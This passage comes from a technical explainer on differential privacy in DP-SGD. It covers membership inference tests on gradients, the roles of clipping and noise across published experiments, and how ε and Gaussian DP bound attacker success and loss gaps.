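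Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, found a similar contrast between models. They used random allocation and proved that μ approaches the same limit as under Poisson sampling. The optimal attack almost reached the theoretical maximum on a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-100, but their attacks on ResNet-18, a deep image network, stayed close to random guessing. Deep networks may leak less, or the attacks on them may be weaker, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

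### The best test against a noisy gradient

The derivation so far uses the loss, but an attacker who sees the updates can work with the gradients directly. This is possible in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model and exchange updates. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) derives the optimal test for whether a batch average includes a given gradient. The attacker in this test knows the mean and covariance of gradients in the population but not the other records in the batch.

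1. Compute the candidate record's gradient at the current parameters.
2. Measure its distance from the published batch average, giving less weight to directions in which gradients vary a lot.
3. Guess "member" if the distance is small, because a member pulls the average towards itself.

For large batches and many parameters, this test is about as hard as telling apart two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by

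μ_step = (d + (2n′ − 1)K) / (n′ · √(2d + 4n′K)).

Here d is the number of parameters and n′ is the effective batch size, which the noise increases. K measures how unusual the candidate's gradient is. It is the gradient's squared length after rescaling so that gradients vary equally in every direction. A typical record has a K of about d. When n′ is large and K is at least d, the formula is roughly √(K/n′), which is again a shift divided by a spread. The spread now comes from the other records in the batch as well as the noise.

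Leemann and colleagues trained only the last layer, with 650 parameters, in their CIFAR-10 experiment. For a typical record and a batch of 500, the formula gives μ_step = √(650/500) = 1.14 without noise. A record with four times the K would have a μ_step of 2.3. Without clipping, K has no upper limit, and they note that some gradients could then distort the average enough to reveal their membership.

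DP noise has surprisingly little effect in this formula. In the notation used here, the effective batch size is n′ = n + σ², so noise with σ = 1 raises a batch of 500 to 501 and leaves μ_step at 1.14. The ordinary DP limit for the same step is lower, at 1/σ = 1. The effect is small because the proof has to allow for clipped gradients that vary mostly along a single direction, the case where noise would matter least. Leemann and colleagues say that their approach is deliberately broad and that a finer analysis could improve it.

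Their guarantee is also weaker than differential privacy because it assumes that the training data and the candidate are random draws from the same population. Under this guarantee, their CIFAR-10 model needed no added noise for a μ of 0.86 or more.

The experiments are also relevant to the √T in the ratio. If five steps gave independent evidence, μ would rise from 1.14 to about 2.5, but the attack improved only slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on two tables of purchase and income data. Leemann and colleagues explain that successive updates are not independent and change the average gradient too little to provide much new information. They ran this test without DP noise. Averaging over steps should help an attacker more against DP-SGD, which draws fresh noise at every step.

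*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who sees successive versions of a model. It derives a similar likelihood-ratio test and shows, for averages of normally distributed data, that two consecutive releases isolate the batch that contained the target. In a single final release, the target's signal mixes with that of all the other data and weakens as more data arrive. For DP-SGD, this means that an attacker who knows when a record entered has a signal-to-noise ratio of up to 1/σ for that step, while the final loss also includes the noise from every other step.

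### Where the linear picture fails

The derivation assumes that the loss is linear, that g keeps the same length and direction, and that one step does not change the effect of the next. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a neural network.

The gradient usually shrinks as the model fits a record. With cross-entropy, g approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and the loss can't fall below zero. The linear formula therefore overstates the shift for records the model has already learned well.

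Later steps can also undo part of the effect of earlier ones. If the loss curves upwards around a good fit, training moves the parameters back towards that fit and removes part of any displacement, including the part due to x. Suppose each step removes a fraction α of the existing displacement. The signal and noise from earlier steps both fade, and after many steps the ratio settles at about q√(2/α)/σ, the value it would reach after 2/α steps without fading. With α = 0.001, the ratio in the running example would be 0.45 instead of 1, and further training would not raise it.

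*High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) works out these dynamics for linear regression with noisy updates and no clipping. In its equations, the difference a record makes at its own step shrinks exponentially as training continues, so records used early are better hidden in the final model than records used late. But Steinke and colleagues found that such fading does not always improve privacy. With T = 3, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, a run that halves the old displacement at each step has an ε of at least 2.274, compared with 2.222 for a run without fading. Across the wider range of settings they tried, the excess was at most 3%.

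The linear estimate fails completely for some other constructions. Steinke and colleagues designed a training objective that copies the noisy reading from each step into a separate parameter, so the final model contains every reading. *It's Our Loss* (2024) gives a non-convex loss, one whose surface can have many valleys, for which the final model leaks as much to attacks as the standard accounting allows. It concludes that no general theorem for non-convex losses can give better privacy when only the final model is released. Both constructions are artificial, and *It's Our Loss* leaves open whether ordinary losses can leak as much. q√T/σ is therefore a useful estimate of what attacks on the final model can achieve, but only the accountant's figure is a guarantee.

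The loss on x may also miss part of the evidence in the parameters. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) derives the optimal membership score for a model trained by SGD and finds that it depends on the loss, on how strongly the record influences the parameters, and on how that influence lines up with the final model. In the simple one-step picture, the loss contains all the evidence because the noise is equal in all directions. Over a real run, the randomness differs between directions, so an attacker with the parameters can do better than one who sees only losses.

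### Why the histograms merge

Diagrams of DP's effect often show the distributions of member and non-member losses moving closer together as ε falls. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) includes such a schematic and attributes the change to noise that flattens the model's confidence in each record.

The mean distance between the humps follows from the one-record calculation. The loss gap is the average, over all records, of how much training on a record lowers its own loss. In the linear picture, that amount is

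(ηT/n) · |g| · min(|g|, C),

where n is the number of training records. Clipping reduces this for records with long gradients, by a factor of ten for the record with |g| = 10 in the earlier table. The noise multiplier doesn't appear, because the noise has mean zero and moves the loss up as often as down. To first order, then, clipping narrows the average gap and noise hides what is left of it for each record. In real training noise also changes the gap, through the curvature that the linear picture ignores.

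Clipping and noise both make the model fit its training examples, or members, less well. If a private version of Jebreel and Sánchez's overfitted CIFAR-10 network had the same mean loss on non-members as the original, its mean loss on members would have to rise about seventyfold to close the gap. DP-SGD usually raises non-member losses too, so member losses have to rise even further.

Clipping limits the influence of badly fitted records. In ordinary SGD, a record with a high loss has a large gradient and so a strong influence on the model, which is how a network eventually memorises mislabelled pictures. If gradients are clipped to length 1, a record with a gradient of length 10 has no more influence than one with a gradient of length 1. The model learns the patterns that many records support, and the exceptions only slowly.

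Near a good fit, the loss surface curves upwards in most directions, so the random displacement caused by noise raises the loss on average, for members and non-members alike. Lin and colleagues split the expected loss on new data into the loss that noiseless training would reach, the effect of random sampling and the effect of DP noise. For the simplest case in their model, with unit-variance uncorrelated features and a constant learning rate γ, their equations imply that the DP part levels off at s²γ/4, where s is the standard deviation of the noise added to each gradient. Doubling s quadruples this floor, and training for more steps at the same learning rate does not lower it.

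A lower learning rate reduces the floor but also slows learning. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (2025) tracks the test loss of regression with clipping and noise. It proves near-optimal results with a schedule that steadily lowers the learning rate during training.

Experiments on a neural network show the same floor on members' loss. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on the PrivatePower dataset. The training loss levelled off higher with each increase in the noise multiplier σ from 0.03 to 0.2, and it was lowest for the model trained without clipping or noise. Values of σ this small give almost no formal privacy, but they still made the model fit its members measurably worse.

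Training can also bring the histograms together without any privacy guarantee. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) measured the distance between member and non-member losses on a scale from 0 to 1. A VGG-16 image network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.87 with no defence and 0.14 with RelaxLoss, which pushes the two distributions together but adds no calibrated noise. Such a defence may work well on average, but it does not limit the ratio for an individual record.

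Merged histograms can hide a clear signal about one record, even under DP-SGD. The loss of the record with |g| = 2 in the earlier table shifts by 0.02. If every record's loss shifts by that amount, and losses vary between records with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attacker who applies one loss threshold to all records gets an AUC of only 0.51. An attacker who knows the two loss distributions of the |g| = 2 record, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, gets an AUC of 0.76.

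### When non-member losses do not rise

Noise can occasionally improve the model on new data. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a classification task in which each input has one part that determines the label and one part that is random. When the useful part is weak enough, a small network trained with ordinary gradient descent memorises the random part. Its training loss becomes as small as desired, but its test loss never falls below 0.1. With noise in the gradients and a suitable stopping time, the same network can reach low training and test losses, so here the gap closes because non-member losses fall.

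The result depends on a specific range of signal strengths, and Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that such cases exist. They also left out clipping. The result is evidence that DP-SGD does not always reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show what will happen on a typical dataset.

Ding and colleagues analysed a very similar network, also without clipping, and reached a less favourable conclusion. Noisy training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training to learn the useful part. If ordinary training memorises the random part, noisy training also memorises it when ε is above a threshold that depends on the signal strength and the number of records. The training loss then becomes small while the test loss stays high.

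A fixed DP guarantee for the whole run would rule out that outcome. For a loss between 0 and 1, differential privacy implies that the mean loss on non-members is at most e^ε times the mean loss on members, plus δ, so if the training loss were close to zero, the test loss would be too. The ε in Ding and colleagues' theorem is therefore better read as a measure of the noise level than as a guarantee for the finished model. Their result applies to training with too little noise, or too many steps, to keep the total ε small.

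## How much of the protection comes from clipping, and how much from noise?

In experiments on image classifiers and shopping records, clipping alone removes most of the leakage that attacks can detect, and a little noise removes most of the rest. Clipping protects language models and forecasting models less, and newer attacks detect more leakage in clipped models than older attacks did. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee.

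The experiments compare up to three versions of the same model: one with ordinary training, one with clipping only (σ = 0), and one with clipping and noise. No version adds noise to unclipped gradients, so the experiments measure the effect of adding noise to clipping, but not the effect of noise alone.

### Clipping against older attacks

The experiments from before 2025 are now history, because attacks have improved since, but they set the pattern that later work tested. Carlini and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of clipping norm and noise multiplier, then attacked them with LiRA. The networks reached these accuracies:

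| Noise multiplier σ | C = 10 | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 36.9% | 43.3% | 61.3% |

Clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably. At the higher clipping norms, very little noise reduced the attack to chance, even though the proven ε was enormous.

In the table, lowering the clipping norm C from 10 to 1 without noise reduces accuracy by 23 points. Noise reduces accuracy most when C is high, because its standard deviation is σC. At σ = 0.2, it reduces accuracy by about ten points at C = 10, by 1.4 points at C = 5, and not at all at C = 1. The most accurate of the six noisy networks therefore used the middle clipping norm, C = 5.

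Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, ran a similar grid on Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and reported the most successful of several attacks on each model. Ordinary training reached 80.85% test accuracy, and the best attack identified 14.37% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Clipping at C = 10 without noise cut that to 3.86% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Clipping at C = 1 cut it to 0.67% but lowered accuracy by 8.2 points.

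Loose clipping protected non-members much less than members. Chen and Pattabiraman also measured the share of non-members an attacker could rule out while wrongly ruling out only 0.1% of members. Clipping at C = 10 reduced this share from 14.62% to 9.36%, a 36% cut, compared with 73% for members. Clipping at C = 1 reduced it to 0.62%.

### A stronger attack on clipped models

*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) introduces an attack that works in rounds. It first runs an ordinary attack such as LiRA and picks out the examples whose membership it can infer most reliably. It then trains new shadow models on datasets that agree with those verdicts, which sharpens the test for the remaining examples. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) compares this cascading attack with LiRA on a ResNet-50 image network trained on CIFAR-10 with C = 10:

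| Training | ε | Accuracy | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Cascading attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 90.05% | 8.45% | 9.71% |
| Clipping only | infinite | 81.86% | 1.36% | 2.80% |
| σ = 0.2 | over 1,000 | 48.62% | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| σ = 0.5 | 31 | 36.45% | 0.21% | 0.29% |
| σ = 1 | 4 | 30.48% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Random guessing would find 0.1% of members. Clipping accounts for most of the fall under both attacks, but it cuts LiRA's success by 84% and the cascading attack's by only 71%, so its apparent benefit depends on the attack used. The cascading attack finds only 15% more members than LiRA against ordinary training, but twice as many against the clipped model. Noise narrows the difference in percentage points again, because the cascading attack needs some reliable membership predictions to build on and noise leaves few of them.

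Raising σ from 0 to 0.2 at the same clipping norm lowers accuracy by 33 points here, compared with ten in the networks of Carlini and colleagues. A network that mislabels more than half of its pictures has learned little about any of them, so some of the drop in leakage probably comes from this failure to learn. Neither experiment separates that effect from the protection noise gives by masking individual records.

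### Secrets that appear many times

Clipping limits what one record contributes, but the same personal detail may appear in many records. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the effect of this repetition by fine-tuning four language models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks. They added 800 canaries, each an email address or phone number with its preceding text, and repeated each one between 1 and 50 times. They kept another 1,000 similar canaries out of the training data for comparison.

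Each model was trained in three ways: without protection, with clipping at C = 1, and with clipping plus enough noise for ε = 5. All runs used the same learning rate and batch size and made three passes over the data. The next table gives the loss gap between the unseen canaries and the trained ones, along with accuracy on MNLI, a task with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another.

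| Model | Gap, ordinary | Gap, clipping | Gap, clipping and noise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, clipping | Accuracy, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.358 | 0.211 | 0.018 | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.638 | 0.594 | near 0 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.227 | 0.250 | near 0 | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0.212 | 0.178 | near 0 | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

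Clipping narrowed the gap by 41% for LLaMA and by 7% for Gemma 2, but slightly widened it for Gemma 3. It reduced accuracy very little and often improved it. Adding noise closed nearly the whole gap in all four models but lowered accuracy by 12 to 33 points. With noise, VaultGemma did about as well as random guessing on MNLI.

Noor and colleagues also gave each model the text before a canary and checked whether it produced the missing address or number. For canaries that appeared 20 times, clipping cut LLaMA's extraction rate from 94.7% to 38.7%. For those that appeared 50 times, the rate was 100% with or without clipping. Gemma 3 reproduced 61.7% of the canaries that appeared 50 times after ordinary training and 83.3% after training with clipping. With noise, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded.

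This is partly because clipping caps each copy of a secret separately. Fifty copies can together contribute 50C in one pass over the data, so clipping delays memorisation without preventing it. The optimiser may also matter. These models were trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, AdamW largely undoes the reduction, and clipping then changes only how much weight each record has relative to the others. This would help to explain why clipping has such uneven effects, although Noor and colleagues did not test it.

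Their result for noise is also stronger than ε = 5 guarantees, because that guarantee covers one training example, not a secret that appears in 50. The zero extraction rate has therefore been shown only for the attacks they tested. Noor and colleagues warn that adaptive prompts or more samples per canary could reveal further leakage.

### Overlapping records in a forecasting model

Clipping gave even less protection to a model that forecasts household electricity use. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a network called N-HiTS to predict the next 20 hours of consumption from the previous 100. They attacked it with a version of LiRA that combines several measures of forecast error, and with a neural network trained to recognise members from the forecasts and the true values. The third column of the table gives the forecasts' mean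 absolute error (lower is better).

| σ | C | Mean absolute error | Neural-network attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA variant, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.089 | 7.12% | 3.32% |
| 0 | 10 | 0.092 | 5.69% | 3.02% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.094 | 5.71% | 2.85% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.098 | 4.91% | 1.91% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.105 | 3.26% | 1.88% |

Clipping reduced the success of the neural-network attack by a fifth and that of the LiRA variant by a tenth. These reductions may be small because few gradients in this model have a norm above 10, so clipping would change little. A noise multiplier of 0.2, which almost stopped the attacks on CIFAR-10, made no clear difference here. With a noise multiplier of 1, the forecasting error was 19% higher than without protection, and the neural-network attack still found 33 times as many members as random guessing.

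The leakage that remains at σ = 1 exceeds the differential privacy bound for a single record. The training data held about 298,000 records, and each batch held 1,024. If training used Poisson sampling and ran for 50 passes, the limit Johansson and colleagues set, the normal approximation gives μ ≈ 0.54. An attack on one record could then identify at most about 0.5% of members at a 0.1% FPR, but the neural-network attack identified 3.26%.

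The way the dataset was built probably explains this. Each of the 20 training households supplied 14,881 overlapping windows, and the experiment included or left out whole households. An attacker who tests one window can therefore draw on the influence of thousands of similar ones. Clipping and noise act on each window separately, so neither is strong enough to hide a household.

### How much a trace of noise adds

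Evidence that very little noise might be enough goes back to 2019, when researchers hid a canary in the training text of a small language model that predicts one character at a time. The canary was a sentence containing a random nine-digit number. They measured how well the model had memorised it by its exposure, which is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true one),

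where the rank is the canary's position when the model orders all possible numbers from most to least likely. With a billion possible numbers, the exposure can be at most about 30, and a number the model has not memorised has an exposure of about 1.

Without differential privacy, the number had an estimated exposure of 31.0 and could be extracted. With clipping at C = 10 and so little noise that ε was 10⁹, the exposure was 2.8, which places the true number in roughly the top seventh of the candidates, and the test loss rose only from 1.17 to 1.26. At ε = 5.26, the exposure fell to 1.8, but the test loss rose to 1.41. Clipping may therefore have provided most of the protection, though the experiment had no matching run with clipping alone to test this.

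Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise, and also controlled for how much the model had learned. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 1B on emails from the Enron corporation, with C = 1 and σ set to 0 or 1/256. Each canary appeared once. The model reached the held-out loss of ordinary training after about 1,200 steps with clipping alone and after 2,700 with noise added.

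Leakage was measured as an empirical μ, the value implied by the attack's success. A μ above 1.35 was treated as a cause for concern, because at 1.35 an attacker can find 75% of members while wrongly accusing 25% of non-members. After about 1,350 steps, leakage was markedly lower with clipping and noise of σ = 1/256 than with clipping alone. It stayed above the threshold for only one kind of canary, emails that a language model had written with its randomness turned up slightly so that they were plausible but unusual.

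After the noisy model had continued training to 2,700 steps and matched the held-out loss of ordinary training, these model-written emails were still the only canary type to exceed the threshold. An auditor using only real emails, random strings and the other established types would have judged the noise sufficient, so a small amount of noise protects less than those canaries suggest.

### Why clipping alone proves nothing

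Without noise, an attacker who sees the sum of the clipped gradients and knows all the other gradients can tell with certainty whether a given record was in the batch. A smaller clipping norm C brings the sums with and without the record closer together, but they still differ, so ε is infinite for every C.

Very little noise is enough to make ε finite, but not small enough to be useful. At σ = 1/256, a single step has a μ of 256. Mitchell and colleagues calculate a μ of about 572 for a record used in five steps, and about 13,000 for one used in every step. For the Purchase100 models, Chen and Pattabiraman give ε = 12,069 at σ = 0.1, 62.5 at σ = 0.5 and 10.9 at σ = 0.9. Even at ε = 10.9, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of 54,000. Brännvall similarly tested σ = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and only σ = 1 gave a non-vacuous guarantee.

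A developer who clips without noise, or who tunes DP-SGD for accuracy and accepts a vacuous guarantee, has only attack results as evidence of privacy. On attack results, DP-SGD has strong competitors. Chen and Pattabiraman's defence trains the model to be less confident and replaces its output scores with low-confidence ones, without changing the predicted label. On Purchase100, the best attack against it identified 0.40% of members, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. With DP-SGD at σ = 0.5, the best attack identified 0.5% of members, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. Neither defence came with a useful formal guarantee, and DP-SGD would need considerably more noise to provide one.

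Attacks on clipped models may also underestimate leakage because most canaries were not designed with clipping in mind. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) constructs canaries by simulating how a model would train on them and adjusting them to be easier to detect. Including clipping in the simulation raises both the attack's TPR at a 5% FPR and the audit's lower bound on ε for DP-SGD at ε = 10.

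## What does a given epsilon prove about every attack?

A training run with a given ε can multiply any attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for δ. At ε = 6 that factor is about 403, so this bound alone rules out almost no attacks. DP-SGD's noise gives a much stronger guarantee than a single (ε, δ) pair expresses. In the running example, ε = 6 alone would allow an attacker to find 99.75% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, but the full guarantee limits any attacker to about 15.5% at that rate.

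These limits hold even for an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every other record and sees every noisy update. Practical attackers know less and usually do worse.

### Limits that follow from ε

Suppose δ = 0, and an attacker thinks it equally likely that a record is in the training data or not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by the probability of getting that model with the record, divided by the probability of getting it without. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so the attacker can never be more than

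1 / (1 + e^(−ε))

sure of either answer. The best attacker always picks the likelier answer, so this is also the highest possible success rate. It is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.75% at ε = 6.

*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) proves this limit and shows that some algorithms reach it. In the paper's example, the dataset contains one of two possible records. The algorithm outputs the correct record with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) and the other record otherwise, so an attacker who guesses the output record is correct with the same probability.

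Bounds on the advantage became tighter over several papers. The starting point is the definition of differential privacy, applied to the event that the attacker guesses "member":

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With δ = 0, subtracting the FPR from both sides of TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR. The FPR cannot exceed 1, which gives Yeom and colleagues' bound of e^ε − 1. Above ε = 0.69, this bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. In *That which we call private* (2019), Erlingsson and colleagues kept δ, rearranged the inequality into a lower limit on the FPR, and used the limit TPR ≤ 1. Their bound is 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), which is always below 1.

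Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, also used the event that the attacker guesses "non-member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Adding the two inequalities and solving for the advantage gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

| ε (δ = 0) | Yeom and colleagues | *That which we call private* | Humphries and colleagues |
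|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | above 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | above 1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 6 | above 1 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, an attacker with advantage a is right (1 + a)/2 of the time, so for δ = 0 the last column is equivalent to the limit on success. Izzo and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit, so no bound based on ε alone can be lower.

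The two inequalities also limit the TPR at any chosen FPR. At ε = 6 and a 1% FPR, the "member" inequality gives a limit of 403%, which rules nothing out, and the "non-member" inequality gives 99.75%. At a 0.1% FPR, the "member" inequality gives the tighter limit, 40%.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve gives the lowest false-negative rate that any attack can reach at each false-positive rate, and therefore the highest possible TPR, since the false-negative rate is 1 − TPR. One (ε, δ) pair gives only a rough version of this curve, made of straight lines. But a DP-SGD run satisfies many pairs at once, and each adds its own lines.

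The running example satisfies ε = 2 at δ = 0.084 as well as ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first pair would not normally be reported, because a δ of 8.4% looks alarming, but it proves that the TPR at a 1% FPR is at most 7.39 × 1% + 8.4% = 15.8%. Drawing the lines for every pair and keeping the strictest limit at each FPR recovers the whole curve.

For a μ-Gaussian guarantee the curve has a simple formula:

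TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), and advantage ≤ 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attacker's reading averages 0 for non-members and μ for members, and the attacker guesses "member" when the reading exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of non-members. With μ = 1.31, that threshold is 1.02 standard deviations above the members' mean, so it correctly flags 15.5% of members. The advantage is greatest when the threshold is halfway between the means, at 0.655. About 74.4% of members and 25.6% of non-members are above it, a difference of 0.49.

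*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the μ that matches common values of ε. The next table uses its values for δ = 10⁻⁵ and the formulas above.

| ε | μ | Advantage, from ε alone | Advantage, from μ | TPR at 1% FPR, from ε alone | TPR at 1% FPR, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
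| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| **6** | **1.31** | **0.995** | **0.49** | **99.75%** | **15.5%** |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 99.97% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.9999 | 0.68 | 99.996% | 37.2% |

At ε = 1, limits on the true positive rate (TPR) based on ε alone are similar to those based on μ. By ε = 6, the limits based on ε alone are vacuous, but those based on μ still rule out most strong attacks.

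The μ of 1.31 for the running example comes from the normal approximation. The saddle-point ε of 6.2 corresponds to a μ of about 1.35, a TPR limit of 16.5% and an advantage of 0.50. Gomez and colleagues avoid the approximation by computing the run's trade-off curve with a numerical accountant and finding the smallest μ whose guarantee is no stronger than that curve at any point. They also measure how much this μ overstates the risk, and treat it as a practically complete summary of the guarantee if it overstates the advantage by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, runs with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps meet this criterion. The running example has σ = 1, so its developer would have to measure the overstatement.

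They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained to 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8. Its μ was 1.57, which limits an attack's TPR to 61% at a 10% FPR. The single (ε, δ) pair allows a TPR above 99.9% at the same FPR.

### A bound built for DP-SGD

Mahloujifar and colleagues bounded the attacker's advantage directly from the noise and the sampling, without calculating ε. They replaced the last update of the run with the worst case, the single reading in their one-step test. This never lowers the attacker's best advantage. The new reading doesn't depend on earlier steps, so they could move it to the start of the run. Repeating the argument T times turns the whole run into T independent readings.

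The last step is to measure how far apart the readings are with and without the record. The method simulates many sets of readings with the record present and computes the ratio of each set's likelihood with the record to its likelihood without it. It then averages 1 − 1/ratio over the sets, counting zero whenever the ratio is below 1. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of steps and doesn't depend on model size.

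For a DP-SGD run with ε = 4, this gave a maximum advantage of about 0.36, compared with 0.97 from the formula of Humphries and colleagues. The table above gives almost the same figures for ε = 4, though they were derived differently.

The bound is exact for adding or removing a record. If one record replaces another, the advantage can be up to twice as large, which would be 0.98 in the running example. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that this doubling is not exact when the run samples its batches, and they leave the exact figure open.

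### The same limit on the loss gap

A limit on every attacker's advantage is also a limit on the average loss gap, provided the loss has a maximum B. Yeom and colleagues' attack on bounded losses has an advantage of exactly the loss gap divided by B, and no attacker can exceed the proven limit, so

loss gap ≤ B × (limit on the advantage).

The argument covers any bounded quantity computed from the model, including accuracy and confidence. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the general form of this fact, which is that the greatest possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the models trained with and without the record, and that distance limits how much the average of any bounded function can change.

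With the 0–1 loss, the running example's accuracy on members can therefore exceed its accuracy on non-members by at most 49 percentage points, or by 99.5 points if only ε = 6 is known. This is a very loose limit on the average gap, which was 6.3 points for the non-private CIFAR-10 network of Jebreel and Sánchez. The limit is useful because it applies to each record separately, including a mislabelled picture that an ordinary network would get right only by memorising it.

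The trade-off curve gives a tighter bound when the training error is low. An attacker who guesses "non-member" whenever the model is wrong has a false-negative rate equal to the model's error on members. If the running example's model errs on 1% of members, the curve implies that it errs on at most 15.5% of non-members. This equals the earlier TPR limit because a Gaussian trade-off curve is symmetric.

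The bounds apply to cross-entropy only if the developer caps it first. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.01. With that as the cap, the gap in the running example is at most 4.6 × 0.49, or about 2.25. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) point out that a limit on the advantage is useful even when privacy is not the aim, because deep networks rarely have a meaningful guarantee on their generalisation gap.

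### How the starting odds change the result

The figures so far describe an attacker who starts with even odds or who is scored by TPR and FPR. A person whose record is at stake may care more about precision, the share of "member" guesses that are right. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, extended the limit on success to any prior probability p that the record is in the training data. For δ = 0,

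precision ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p).

At ε = 2 and p = 1%, an attacker's "member" guesses are right at most 6.9% of the time. At ε = 6, the limit is 80%. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the same bound in log-odds, as the attacker's starting value plus ε. As ε approaches zero, the limit falls to p, and the attacker learns nothing from the model.

When δ is above zero, ε sets no limit on an attacker's precision. Thudi and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model trained for a single step at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which needs a noise multiplier of 4.04. If the target record is in the data, it lowers the parameter by 1 on average. An attacker who guesses "member" only when the parameter is extremely low can be as sure as they like, because the probability ratio has no upper limit in the tail of a normal distribution.

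The trade-off curve shows that such outcomes are very rare. In this example μ is about 0.25. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that, at this μ, an attack that identifies one in every 100,000 members is right about membership at most 76% of the time when each candidate is equally likely to be a member or a non-member. An attacker can exceed that precision only by identifying even fewer members.

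In the running example, if one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attacker who accepts a 1% FPR has a precision of at most 13.5%. At a 0.1% FPR the limit rises to about 27%, but the attacker finds at most 3.7% of members.

A developer with more data than needed can train on a random part of it, which lowers p for everyone in the pool. Thudi and colleagues ran LiRA on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD at several values of ε, and the attack's precision depended more on the share of the data used for training than on ε. In *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference* (2024), they conclude that training on less data can hurt accuracy less than using a smaller ε when membership inference is the only concern.

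Part of that result would hold whatever the model reveals, because an attacker who ignores the model and always guesses "member" has a precision of p, which falls as p falls. In their comparison, LiRA improved on this baseline most at medium sampling rates and less at low and high ones. But the protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't know which records the developer picked. Someone who learns from another source that a person was probably included starts with a higher p, and the model can still multiply the odds of membership by the same factor.

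### Choosing the noise from a target attack rate

Developers usually choose an ε, find the noise that achieves it, and then translate ε into attack rates. Kulynych and colleagues skip ε and fix the highest TPR they will accept at a given FPR. They then search for the smallest σ that guarantees it, computing the trade-off curve for each σ they try. For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute on ordinary hardware.

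Suppose the developer of the running example wants a TPR of at most 10% at a 1% FPR.

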